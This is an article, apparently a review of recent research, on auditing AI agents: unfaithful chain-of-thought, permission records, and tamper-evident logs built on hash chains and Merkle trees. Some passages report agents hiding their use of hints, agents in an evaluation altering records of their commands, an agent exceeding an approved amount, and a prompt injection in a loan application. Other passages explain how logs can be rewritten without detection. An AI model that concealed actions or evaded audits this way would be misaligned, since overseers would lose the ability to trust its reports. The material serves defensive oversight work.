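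In the extreme case, the model already has the answer when it writes the reason. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model questions with finished answers and had it write reasoning that led to them. They measured how much the reasoning depended on the answer by how much more predictable each next token became when the model could see the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words its reasoning shared with the answer, but made the reasoning depend more on the answer. An instruction such as "do not rationalize" could likewise hide the signs of rationalization without removing the cause. Peng and colleagues were studying how to produce training data, but the same order can easily occur in an agent's log. If the software's form puts the decision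 field above the reason field, the agent writes its reason after it has recorded its decision.

### The reply from task difficulty

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. But it argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hints usually used to test for this are too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. METR expects the chain-of-thought to be more informative when the model needs it to work out the answer.

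METR attached 131 clues of varying difficulty to maths problems that the tested models couldn't solve unaided and whose whole-number answers are hard to guess. One of the harder clues was a software change note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The sentence has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. A model that can't do the counting without writing has to write out some of the work in its reasoning. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three where it plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

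METR reached this result with a relaxed standard. A run passed if the reasoning contained every major step, even if the model misstated where the idea came from. Under the strict standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time by default.

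Newer models show a similar difference between easy and hard hints. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. Simple hints raised the share of answers that followed the hint without disclosing it by 3 to 38 percentage points over the no-hint level, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. Hints that required a calculation raised it by at most 5 points. Some models may have been unable to decode the harder hints, or less inclined to follow them.

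Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing out any steps, while most of the others could not. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to show their work, though so far they often show it anyway. Dhoot and Hao found that concealment stayed below 30% in every combination of model and task they tested, even where the model could have decoded the hint without writing anything out. They warn that models could stop showing their work if developers trained them against monitors.

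A model's written steps can be unsound on hard tasks too. On a Putnam mathematics competition problem, Arcuschin and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet try one example, then write that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every remaining case. Its final answer was correct, but it had not shown any of that examination.

### Routine decisions

Much of the work that companies give to agents is easy in METR's sense. An agent can understand that a customer will leave a bad review, or find a rule that permits the refund, without writing out its reasoning. The reply based on task difficulty is therefore weakest for the routine decisions that a shop's agent makes all day. It is stronger for a complicated fraud investigation, where the agent may need the text to keep track of the evidence.

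METR reports one result that seems to help with easy cases. Its automated detector caught 99% of clue use even when the clues needed no reasoning, and it correctly cleared 96.2% of runs without a clue. But the detector was checking maths problems that the model couldn't solve, where a correct answer without a valid derivation is suspicious. The refund wouldn't raise that suspicion, because a cracked tank justifies the money. The opinion questions in the study by Gema and colleagues are closer to the refund case, since a model can defend either side. On those questions, a monitor running GPT-5.6-Luna ranked an answer that followed the user's preference above one that didn't follow it only 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the preference had arrived through a tool, letting the monitor read the reasoning made no detectable difference.

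## The case for recording inputs, permissions and effects instead of reasons

If a written reason can leave out whatever led an agent to issue a refund, one response is to stop relying on written reasons. On this view, a log should record the model's inputs, the action the agent requested, who or what allowed it, and what happened next, because none of these depends on the agent's own account. The log should not include an explanation of why the model chose the action.

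*NovaFabric* makes this case most clearly. Its system records what crosses the boundary between the agent program and everything else: model calls, tool calls, file changes, network traffic and human approvals. It then seals these records into a package called a Run Capsule. The paper leaves the model's internal reasoning out of scope and distinguishes what an agent "reports" about its reasoning from what the agent and its tools "demonstrably did".

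The model's text also crosses that boundary, so a capsule may well contain the sentence "photograph shows a cracked tank". The seal is evidence that the model produced this sentence at that point in the run, but not that the agent paid because of the crack.

A system that records only observable events can still miss some of them. In tests, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But it doesn't yet cover some types of event, so its average completeness was only 0.652 out of 1, measured against the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios were supposed to produce.

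### Who authorised the action

Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that records of inputs, permissions and effects are useful in disputes. The first demand in any contested deal, he argues, is "show me the mandate", meaning who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened, and the agent's own confident explanation is then worth very little. He describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under 25 dollars. An 18-dollar refund went through, and the software stopped a 40-dollar one regardless of the model's assessment. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, and that fuller records become necessary when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. He cites no dispute that such a record settled.

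*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) turns the mandate into a signed file that software can enforce. The signer, a person or company, lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on each argument, the period of validity, and whether each kind of call runs automatically, waits for a human or never runs. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call and denies anything the mandate doesn't cover. The log entry contains the call, the exact version of the mandate, the outcome, and the result of each condition. It also includes a statement of purpose taken from the mandate, so the purpose comes from the signer rather than the agent. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

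Limits on single actions can be easy to get around. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a support agent that needs human approval for large refunds but could reach the same result by issuing several small credits or upgrading what the customer is entitled to. It proposes attaching the approval requirement to the power to give away value, whichever tool the agent uses. The permission record then has to include what the agent did earlier in the session, since a credit that looks harmless alone may be the fourth in a row.

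Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ProofWeave*, start from a different problem. A harmless-looking final answer fits three histories: the agent never tried anything risky, it tried and a control blocked it, or the action ran and left little trace in the answer. Telling these apart takes evidence from the agent, the control and the policy service, which usually keep separate logs. ProofWeave joins the three when the event happens:

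E = Bind(I, D, P)

I stands for the agent's intent and the context of the run, D for the control's decision, and P for a snapshot of the policy in force at the time. Joining them later can be laborious, because an investigator with 101 action records and 101 control records might face up to 10,201 candidate pairs (101 × 101). Lupo and colleagues calculated this figure rather than measuring it.

The word "intent" in ProofWeave could mislead a reader. In the case study of a code-auditing agent, it means the repository, the task's scope, the control objective, the model and the prompt template. These describe the job someone gave the agent but don't explain why it took a particular step.

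### Recomputing the reason for a permission

The strongest argument for this view is that a permission has a reason that anyone can check by calculation. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, writes a permission decision as a function of three things:

d = Eval(A, P, S)

A is the action in a standard form, P is the policy, S is the system state that the policy refers to, and d is the decision. The function uses no randomness and no language model, so the same three inputs always give the same decision.

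Suppose the only rule in version 12 of the shop's policy is to allow refunds under 500 dollars on orders less than 30 days old. The customer ordered the coffee machine on 1 March, and the agent requests the 450-dollar refund on 10 March. The record stores the action (refund 450 dollars on this order), the policy version (12) and the state (the order date and the request date). Applying the rule to this record gives the decision "allow", because the refund is under 500 dollars and the order is 9 days old.

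A year later, an auditor can repeat the calculation without the agent, the model or anyone's explanation. Fatmi's replay of past decisions "explicitly excludes agent reasoning" because rerunning a model would reintroduce randomness. But the auditor needs the right inputs, as three reruns of the same refund show, assuming the shop lowered its limit to 400 dollars in April.

| Policy used | Date used | Amount test | Age test | Result |
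|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 10 March, as stored | 450 < 500: yes | 9 < 30: yes | Allow |
| April version | 10 March, as stored | 450 < 400: no | 9 < 30: yes | Deny |
| Version 12 | Date of the audit, a year later | 450 < 500: yes | 374 < 30: no | Deny |

Only the first row explains the original decision. An auditor who had lost the policy version or the date might conclude that the agent broke a rule it had satisfied. The second row shows whether the shop would allow the same refund under the new policy. Fatmi reran past actions under a stricter policy, and some that the system had permitted were denied.

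Recomputation can also expose a faulty ruling. If the record contains "allow" and the rerun gives "deny", either the component that ruled on the call went wrong or the record is inaccurate. Shaw applies a similar check before the action runs. Two separate engines evaluate every policy, and the system gives no decision if their results differ on any rule.

None of this works unless the rule existed before the case. B argues that a deadline worked out for one case, without an earlier rule, looks the same as a justification written afterwards by the party it excuses.

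### Where the calculation stops

An exact rerun requires the original inputs. Fatmi's log entries hold only fingerprints of the action and the state, plus a policy version number, so the shop must store the originals elsewhere. Those originals must also be facts that a rule can use, such as an amount or a date. A photograph doesn't qualify under a rule that allows refunds for damaged goods, because someone has to decide whether it shows damage.

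If a model makes that judgment, the auditor can recompute only what follows from it, such as that the refund was allowed if the item was "damaged". The same problem arises when companies use one agent to judge another, a practice *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls "all the rage". The paper requires policies to be deterministic and treats the judging agent's answer as another step in the run. The answer is then a recorded input, but nobody can recompute how the judging agent reached it.

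*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that outside sources sign the facts a policy relies on, so that a third party can check the signatures and re-evaluate the policy. For the refund, a courier might sign the delivery date. A signature identifies who vouched for a fact, but the fact may still be wrong.

Even with correct inputs, the calculation explains only why the shop's software allowed the refund, not why the agent proposed it. An agent that refunded every customer who threatened a bad review would pass version 12 each time, as long as the orders were recent and the amounts small. The designers accept this. Racioppi writes that the limits in a mandate bound "authority, not judgment", and the five-plane paper says that its architecture does nothing to improve an agent that keeps proposing poor but authorised actions.

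The agent's own choice has no equivalent of version 12. An investigator can rerun the model, but NovaFabric's exact mode guarantees identical output only if the original run was deterministic. Its default mode feeds the stored model responses back into the program, so it copies the choice instead of recomputing it. Even a perfect rerun would only reproduce the refund request.

Stored inputs let an investigator rerun the case without the threatened review. The shop can also compare thousands of past cases to see whether customers who made threats got refunds more often than others with similar complaints. Neither test uses the agent's stated reason. The comparison could mislead if, say, customers with worse damage were also more likely to make threats, but it would at least give the shop grounds to look further.

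### Whether to keep the written reason anyway

The main objection is that leaving out written reasons throws away evidence that people could test. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of two investigations of the same database fault. In both, the agent checks the listener, the program that accepts connections to the database. One agent checks it because it is working through the system layer by layer, the other because it spotted a code in the error message. The tool calls are identical, so an engineer can't tell from them alone which approach finds faults faster.

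Written reasoning can also give early warning of a problem that a log of effects would show only after the agent had acted. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), intent and safety-relevant behaviour often appear in the reasoning before any external action reflects them.

A mismatch from Oracle, whose engineers wrote the reasoning-provenance paper, best illustrates what the objectors want to keep. An agent reported that it was searching the Montreal region, but its tool call specified Ashburn. The engineers' design uses software to intercept each call and compare it with the agent's report. The intercepted call shows where the search went, which supports the observable-only view. But without the agent's statement, the log would contain an ordinary search of Ashburn, and nobody would have had reason to question it. The comparison tested a claim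 about an action, which is easier to check than a claim about a motive.

Those who would leave reasons out can reply that most readers will believe a recorded reason without running such tests. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgment of one scenario, along with its reasoning. For some participants, the researchers had inserted errors into the reasoning. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, and when it included invented details, 66% did. Only 39% did when it skipped an important step, compared with 15.5% when the reasoning was sound. Average agreement with the verdict was 4.00 on a seven-point scale when a step was skipped, barely below the 4.21 for sound reasoning.

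This is a problem for written reasons, because models in the hint experiments also failed by leaving things out. An auditor may be in a worse position than Park's participants, who could at least compare the reasoning with the scenario. If a refund reason omits the threatened review, nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

The evidence that explanations mislead people in general is weaker. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. People who read the model's reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, against 57.3% for people who saw only the answer. The paper concludes that such reasoning is persuasive but not informative, but people who read it also judged more answers correctly (60.4%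 against 53.8%). The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) among those who read arguments both for and against the answer. With about 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

There is a good case against presenting an untested reason as the explanation, but a much weaker one for destroying it. *NovaFabric* allows a capsule to carry reasoning records as additional entries, provided that its guarantees don't depend on them. By default, ProofWeave leaves complete model responses out of the shared record and stores hashes and encrypted references instead, which keeps the text out of a casual reader's sight. A shop could treat the agent's reasons in the same way. An investigator could then retrieve the line about the cracked tank and test it, while someone checking whether the refund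 was allowed would see only the amount, the dates and version 12.

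## Can the record be altered without anyone noticing?

A reason logged before a refund is useful later only if nobody has rewritten it, and careful reading is a poor way to check. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change in each of 115 logs of coding-agent runs, such as turning a failed test into a passed one. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. One language model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Developers therefore rely on a computed check that fails if the text changes, however natural the new text looks.

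### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint has 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before. Racioppi uses the standard formula for a log of permission decisions:

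hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses an agreed starting value.

Suppose a shop's log holds three refunds. Entry 2 is for a cracked coffee machine, and the shop later learns that the customer sent the same photograph to six shops. To look less gullible, an employee changes the reason in that entry from "photograph shows a cracked tank" to "photograph doubtful, refunded to avoid a dispute". The fingerprints below are invented and cut to four characters.

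| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund 30 dollars: "power cable missing" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund 450 dollars: "photograph shows a cracked tank" | a94b | e03f |
| 3 | Refund 18 dollars: "delivered four days late" | 52d0 | b67a |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets e03f for entry 2, but the log has a94b, so the check fails. If the employee overwrote a94b with e03f, entry 2 would pass but entry 3 would fail, because its value, 52d0, was calculated partly from a94b.

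### Rewriting the whole chain

The employee can also replace 52d0 with b67a, and then the entire log passes. This takes no special skill or equipment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that writing one chained entry took about 48 microseconds, so an owner could redo 10,000 of them in about half a second. An owner can also delete entries and reseal the chain. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logger for agents, gives the example of an owner who removes the entries from an embarrassing Tuesday.

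Removing the newest entries is even easier, since the remaining ones still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final entry because no later fingerprint depended on it. Their simulated attacker did not recompute the later fingerprints. An owner who did would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

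Signing each entry exposes changes made by anyone who lacks the signing key, but not changes made by the operator, who has it, or by an intruder who has taken over the machine. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect entries written before a break-in. After a complete takeover, the system still can't guarantee that new entries are true, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues accept.

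### Checkpoints over a Merkle tree

If an auditor had noted the fingerprint 52d0 on 10 March, the rewritten log would not match it. One fingerprint, kept where the operator can't reach it, is enough to detect any later change to the entries up to that point. With a simple chain, though, checking a single entry may require recomputing a very long stretch of the log.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) solved this in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* with a version of the Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry into a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs until only one remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes every fingerprint above it, including the root (transparency.dev, *Verifiable data structures*).

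With four entries, an auditor who holds the root can check entry 3 as follows:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3.
2. The operator supplies the fingerprint of entry 4, and the auditor hashes the two together.
3. The operator supplies the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, and the auditor hashes it together with the result of step 2.
4. If the result equals the root, entry 3 was in the tree.

The auditor needed two extra fingerprints and never saw the other three entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more fingerprint, so a log of a million entries requires about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

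A checkpoint is a root that the operator has signed, usually together with the number of entries. If an auditor has last week's checkpoint and today's, the operator can supply a short proof that today's log begins with exactly the entries that last week's contained. An operator who had replaced any of those entries couldn't produce that proof. Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013, uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

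Agent logs usually collect entries into batches. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each batch gets a Merkle root Mₜ, which the software chains to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer matches. Checkpoints also exposed the change to the final entry that the simple chain had missed. But an owner who keeps the only copy of the checkpoints can rewrite them along with the log. Someone also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and point out that a logger who knows nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught.

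### Timestamps and anchors

A timestamp authority is an outside service that receives a fingerprint, adds the time and signs both. It never receives the log. Racioppi plans to have such a service timestamp the checkpoints, ideally one qualified under the EU's eIDAS regulation, because EU law then presumes that the stamped data are intact.

A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time. Suppose the agent logs its reason at 14:02:07, the payment leaves at 14:02:09, and the software has a batch of records that includes the reason stamped at 14:03. The stamp rules out a reason invented a week later, but not one written at 14:02:30, after the money had gone. To prove to an outsider that the reason came first, the software would have to get the stamp before releasing the payment.

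An anchor is a checkpoint that someone outside the operator's control holds. For the logger in Zorz's article, this witness needs to store only two numbers, the count of records and the latest fingerprint. A witness that the operator runs proves nothing to a customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to put a checkpoint:

| Method | Whom or what an auditor must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
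|---|---|---|
| Signed summary sent to the other party | The signing key | Whose key counts |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | No intermediary |

They favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never chose a neutral party, and think the other options may be cheaper and simpler for those that did. Even with a blockchain, the auditor has to know which account belongs to the operator. At the fees they assume, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

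The operator can rewrite a batch until it is anchored. At one entry per second, a batch of 100 leaves entries exposed for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about 23 dollars. The operator can also delay an anchor on purpose, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

These differences matter because an auditor's independence can't make up for weak evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit by the lowest of three scores, one of which is for evidence. An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor who works from the company's self-reported logs gets a zero.

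### Sealing a reason without revealing it

A shop may want to fix its agent's reasons in advance without showing customers' details to whoever holds the anchor. It can publish a hash commitment:

c = H(s ‖ m)

The reason is m, and s is a long random value that the shop keeps secret. On 10 March, the shop publishes c, the fingerprint of s and m together. If a dispute arises, it reveals s and m, and anyone can recompute c. The shop can't swap in another reason, because it would have to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

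The random value prevents someone from working out the recorded content by guessing. Without it, a computer could quickly hash every possible refund up to 500 dollars, only 50,000 amounts when counted in cents, and find the match. Many of an agent's reasons are stock phrases, which would be just as easy to guess. Racioppi uses hash commitments for sensitive details of tool calls so that the log doesn't have to hold large amounts of personal data.

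Bindschaedler and colleagues instead let an auditor read selected entries. The software encrypts each entry with its own key and puts only a fingerprint of the content into the sealed log. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those entries and checks them against the sealed fingerprints. The protection depends on the operator's cooperation, because the software derives all the keys for a batch from a single key, and anyone who obtains that key, for instance by subpoena, can read the entire batch. If the operator loses the encrypted entries, no one can recover them from the fingerprints.

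The recorder leaves out the model's chain-of-thought, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it. An organization that does log a written reason could seal it like any other content.

### Several sealed reasons for one refund

A commitment doesn't prove that no others exist. Before the refund, an operator could seal three reasons separately: the cracked tank, the customer's loyalty, and a wish to avoid a dispute. A week later it could open whichever suited it best, and the check would succeed. Scientists who file several research plans and cite only one create the same problem.

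Sequence numbers prevent an operator from hiding commitments within one log. If the operator opens only one of three commitments, numbered 2, 3 and 4, an auditor can see that two more exist and ask the operator to open them. Removing them would leave a gap in the numbering. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that components outside the agents' control assign a number to every entry on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, and continuously publish their checkpoints to a public log.

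The operator could instead keep three logs, each with a different entry 2. Each log would be consistent by itself, which is why neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree caught any of these forks in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues. Comparing the forks with an anchor exposed all of them. Under their rule, if an operator anchors two checkpoints with the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. This works only if the operator has declared in advance which account it uses, because otherwise it could anchor each log from a different account. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing checkpoints openly or having auditors exchange them, so that an operator can't show each auditor a different history.

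These measures protect an entry only once it has its number and anchor. If the software asks the agent for five reasons and seals only the best, the log will look the same as if the agent had written just one.

### False entries that pass the check

A valid seal is evidence that the text hasn't changed since someone sealed it, but not that the text was true in the first place. Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding agent whose software writes its own log. They added a hash chain and made the software write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

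They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had neither. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if an agent's operator leaves an action out of the record altogether, the signatures, the chain and even an outsider's checkpoint of the submitted entries will still match, because none of them ever included the action.

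A second record did help. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of the traffic between the software and the model, and compared it with the software's log. In one set of runs with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In the refund example, such a ledger could confirm that the model wrote "photograph shows a cracked tank", but not that it paid because of the crack.

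### Agents that expect an audit

An agent may also change what it does because it expects someone to check. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this in a theoretical economic model. The agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and if it commits the violation, it also chooses how much effort to spend hiding it. The developer sets how often to audit and how large the penalty is. For an AI agent, the penalty can be part of its training objective.

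In simplified form, a violation pays when

g − k > p × d × F

Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule, the penalty if it is caught is 100, and 20% of cases are audited. If the agent hides nothing and an audit finds 90% of violations, the expected penalty is 18, so the agent is better off behaving. If it can give up 2 of its gain to conceal the violation and reduce the audit's detection rate to 5%, the expected penalty falls to 1, well below the remaining gain of 8. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would deter the agent again, because the expected penalty would be 10. But if giving up the same 2 lets it erase the evidence entirely, audits never find the violation and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

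In the model, more auditing therefore deters some violations, but an agent that still commits one hides it better, so the chance of catching that agent can fall. Rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out in advance whether it will face an audit, and the developer can make the penalty large enough. If the evidence doesn't survive, the developer has to make concealment harder or make violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping.

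Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some worked out how to make a record of computer commands appear to show different actions. The evidence of the main violation survived these attempts. Gans and Holden instead blame a penalty that could take away no more than an agent's credit for the task, and a scoring method fixed in advance, which made it worth learning how the scoring worked.

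An anchor outside the agent's reach would help evidence survive, provided the violation enters the log before the agent can tamper with the record. It wouldn't help if the agent used a part of the system with weaker logging, which also counts as concealment in the model. How far the model applies to real agents depends on whether training makes them weigh penalties this way. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what an agent prefers to do.

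## Did the record come first, and are any missing?

A hash chain fixes the order of the entries in a log. It can't show whether the shop paid a refund before or after the software wrote the entry for it, and a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes verification. An auditor who wants to rely on a pre-action record has to know that it was written before the action and that no other records are missing. Whether both are true depends on what the software does between the agent's request and the payment.

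### Requests, events and replay

Developers were building programs around logs long before there were AI agents. *Event Sourcing* (2005), by the software design writer Martin Fowler, describes one way to do this. An ordinary ship-tracking program stores each ship's current location, so when the King Roy sails from San Francisco to Hong Kong, the program overwrites the old location. An event-sourced program adds each departure and arrival to a list, and every change of location has to come from an entry in that list. The program's owner can delete the current locations and recompute them from the list, or stop the recomputation partway through to see where every ship was on a given date.

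This doesn't by itself ensure that the record comes first. In Fowler's simplest code example, the program makes the change and then logs the event. A payment system that worked in that order could crash after sending money but before logging the payment, leaving no record of it.

In a companion essay, *Focusing on Events* (2006), Fowler separates commands, which tell a system to do something, from events, which report that something has happened. He adds that a program may react to both in the same way, so the choice of word mainly affects how people think. The distinction matters more to an auditor because a pre-action record is closer to a command. "Refund 450 dollars" remains an accurate account of what the agent requested even if the payment failed, so the log needs a second entry for the outcome. An entry that reads "the rule checker allowed a refund" does report an event, and B wants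 logs built from such events, but it records only the ruling, not the payment.

Fowler also gives every event two timestamps, one for when it happened and one for when the system noticed it. A payment entry with only the second can't show whether the money left before the ruling.

Replaying the list causes trouble when the program deals with outside systems. Replaying a refund mustn't pay the customer again, so Fowler puts a gateway in front of those systems and switches it off during a replay. The gateway also keeps the original answers from outside, because a program that looked up an exchange rate on 5 December needs the same rate when it replays the event on 20 December.

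A model's output is an answer of this kind, so a replay retrieves the stored sentence about the cracked tank without rerunning the model, which might produce something else. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, ran the same 50 loan applications through a model several times with the same prompt, random seed and temperature (a setting for randomness). In each of two later runs, one of the 50 outputs differed from the first run, although Arslan had not checked that the model service respected the seed.

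Even a stored run can be hard to replay. In tests of *NovaFabric*, only two of ten tool-using workloads replayed to the end, because the software supplied the model's stored responses but not yet the tools'.

### Holding the action until the record is on disk

Arslan's system, Janus, follows a rule that Arslan calls "evidence before effect". Applied to the coffee-machine refund, it works like this:

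1. **Propose.** The agent declares the step and its facts: refund 450 dollars on this order.
2. **Decide.** Janus applies its rules to the declared facts and to facts already in the log. If a rule requires an answer from a person or another program, Janus waits, and the answer becomes an entry too.
3. **Write.** The proposal, any answers and the ruling go into a signed hash chain, and Janus waits for the disk to confirm them.
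4. **Release.** Until now, a proxy between the agent and the payment tool has held the call back. It stores a note that the release is starting, then passes the call on.
5. **Record the result.** The tool's reply goes into the log as a separate entry.

If the machine crashes before step 3 is finished, no money has moved. If it crashes during step 4, the log contains a ruling and a release note but no result, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether the payment went out. Janus may send the call again. Its proxy doesn't pass on the identifier that would let the payment system recognise a repeat, so the customer could get the money twice.

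Arslan killed the coordinating program at every transition in a set of test scenarios, 144 times in one setup and 81 in another. Each task resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. But in a test of switching to a backup copy, Janus lost one of 40 writes that it had already acknowledged, and the shortened log still passed verification.

Janus can hold a call, as in step 4, only when the call goes through the proxy. Janus also offers a software library that the agent's own program can use to ask for permission before carrying out the action itself. That program could ignore a refusal and pay anyway, and the log would contain only the refusal. Arslan's experiment with a real model used the library, and its program obeyed refusals. The model approved six loans above a limit of 5,000 euros that its instructions didn't mention. An agent without Janus paid all six, and the agent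 with Janus paid none.

A record made before the agent acts can still be wrong, because Janus decides based on the amount the agent declares. One invented application contained a hidden instruction that led the model to declare 4,000 euros when the applicant wanted 40,000. The model rejected it for another reason. When Arslan replaced the model's approval step with one that approved everything, Janus paid out the 4,000 euros because the declared amount was within the limit.

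A record can also come before the action but not match it. While designing the experiment, Arslan found that an agent could get approval for an amount of 100 and then go ahead with 1,000,000. Janus had tied the approval to the attempt, not the amount. Its audit found nothing wrong because it recomputed each ruling separately, and every entry was valid on its own. Arslan changed the software so that an approval applies only to the exact facts in the request. Later checks found five ways around this fix, and further changes closed them.

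### Showing an outsider which came first

Inside Janus, one program handles both the ruling and the release, so it can put them in order. A shop and its payment provider are separate companies with separate logs. If both logs show a 450-dollar refund for the same purchase, they agree about what happened, but B points out that this doesn't establish which came first. B calls for any record that shows only agreement to be labelled that way.

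B describes two ways to establish the order. In one, the rule checker creates an unpredictable code when it allows the refund, and the provider won't pay without that code. If the provider's payment entry contains the code, the payment must have come after the ruling, even if the two companies' clocks disagree. The code must be single-use, or one ruling could cover any number of refunds. It also needs an expiry time, because the order alone doesn't show how old the permission was. This method would also date the agent's written reason, but only if the rule checker stored the reason before creating the code.

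The other way is to get outside timestamps on both the ruling and the payment. If only the ruling is stamped, you have to take the provider's word for when the money left.

### What survives a crash

Shaw tested whether a log stays complete when parts of the system fail. If the policy decision point in Shaw's product can't store a ruling in its database, it returns an error instead. In each run, Shaw's test software sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, and in most runs it caused a 20-second fault in the middle.

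Shaw used 13 kinds of fault. In eight, Shaw stopped, killed or froze the database, cut its network connection in one of two ways, slowed the connection by one of two amounts, or filled the storage. In the other five, Shaw killed the policy decision point, or killed or froze either the policy engine or the cache that holds call counts. Shaw ran each fault five times, along with five fault-free runs for comparison, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

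After each run, a checker compared the log with a list kept by the client, the software that sends the requests.

| What the client received | Requests | In the log | Not in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruling | 125,112 | 125,112 | 0 |
| An error instead of a ruling | 29,166 | 1 | 29,165 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 | 1,381 |

Every ruling that reached a client was in the log exactly once, and every chain verified. To test whether the checker could detect missing rulings, Shaw repeated the database crash with a weakened setting, under which the database confirms a write before it reaches the disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven rulings that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All seven had gone out within a tenth of a second of the crash. The checker detected all seven losses, but every chain still verified because the lost entries were the newest.

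For the 287 requests in the bottom row, the policy decision point had stored a ruling, but the client never received it. Another 4,548 rulings, 3.6% of the total, reached the client more than two seconds after the request, when Shaw's client library would already have stopped waiting. If the shop's software refuses to act without a ruling, the log would show a 450-dollar refund as allowed even though nobody paid it.

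Shaw also ran 17,810 calls through the real client library, some without faults and some while killing the database, the policy decision point or the cache. Where the settings required a ruling, every call that ran had a recorded permission. One call was refused even though the log contained a ruling for it.

These results are good evidence about one product under the faults Shaw chose. Shaw built both the product and the checker and ran everything on one laptop. Shaw also tested one fault at a time, did not include a power cut, and assumed an honest operator. Most of the risk falls in the fraction of a second around each crash, and Shaw ran each fault only five times, so the large number of requests makes the result look firmer than it is.

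### The price of waiting

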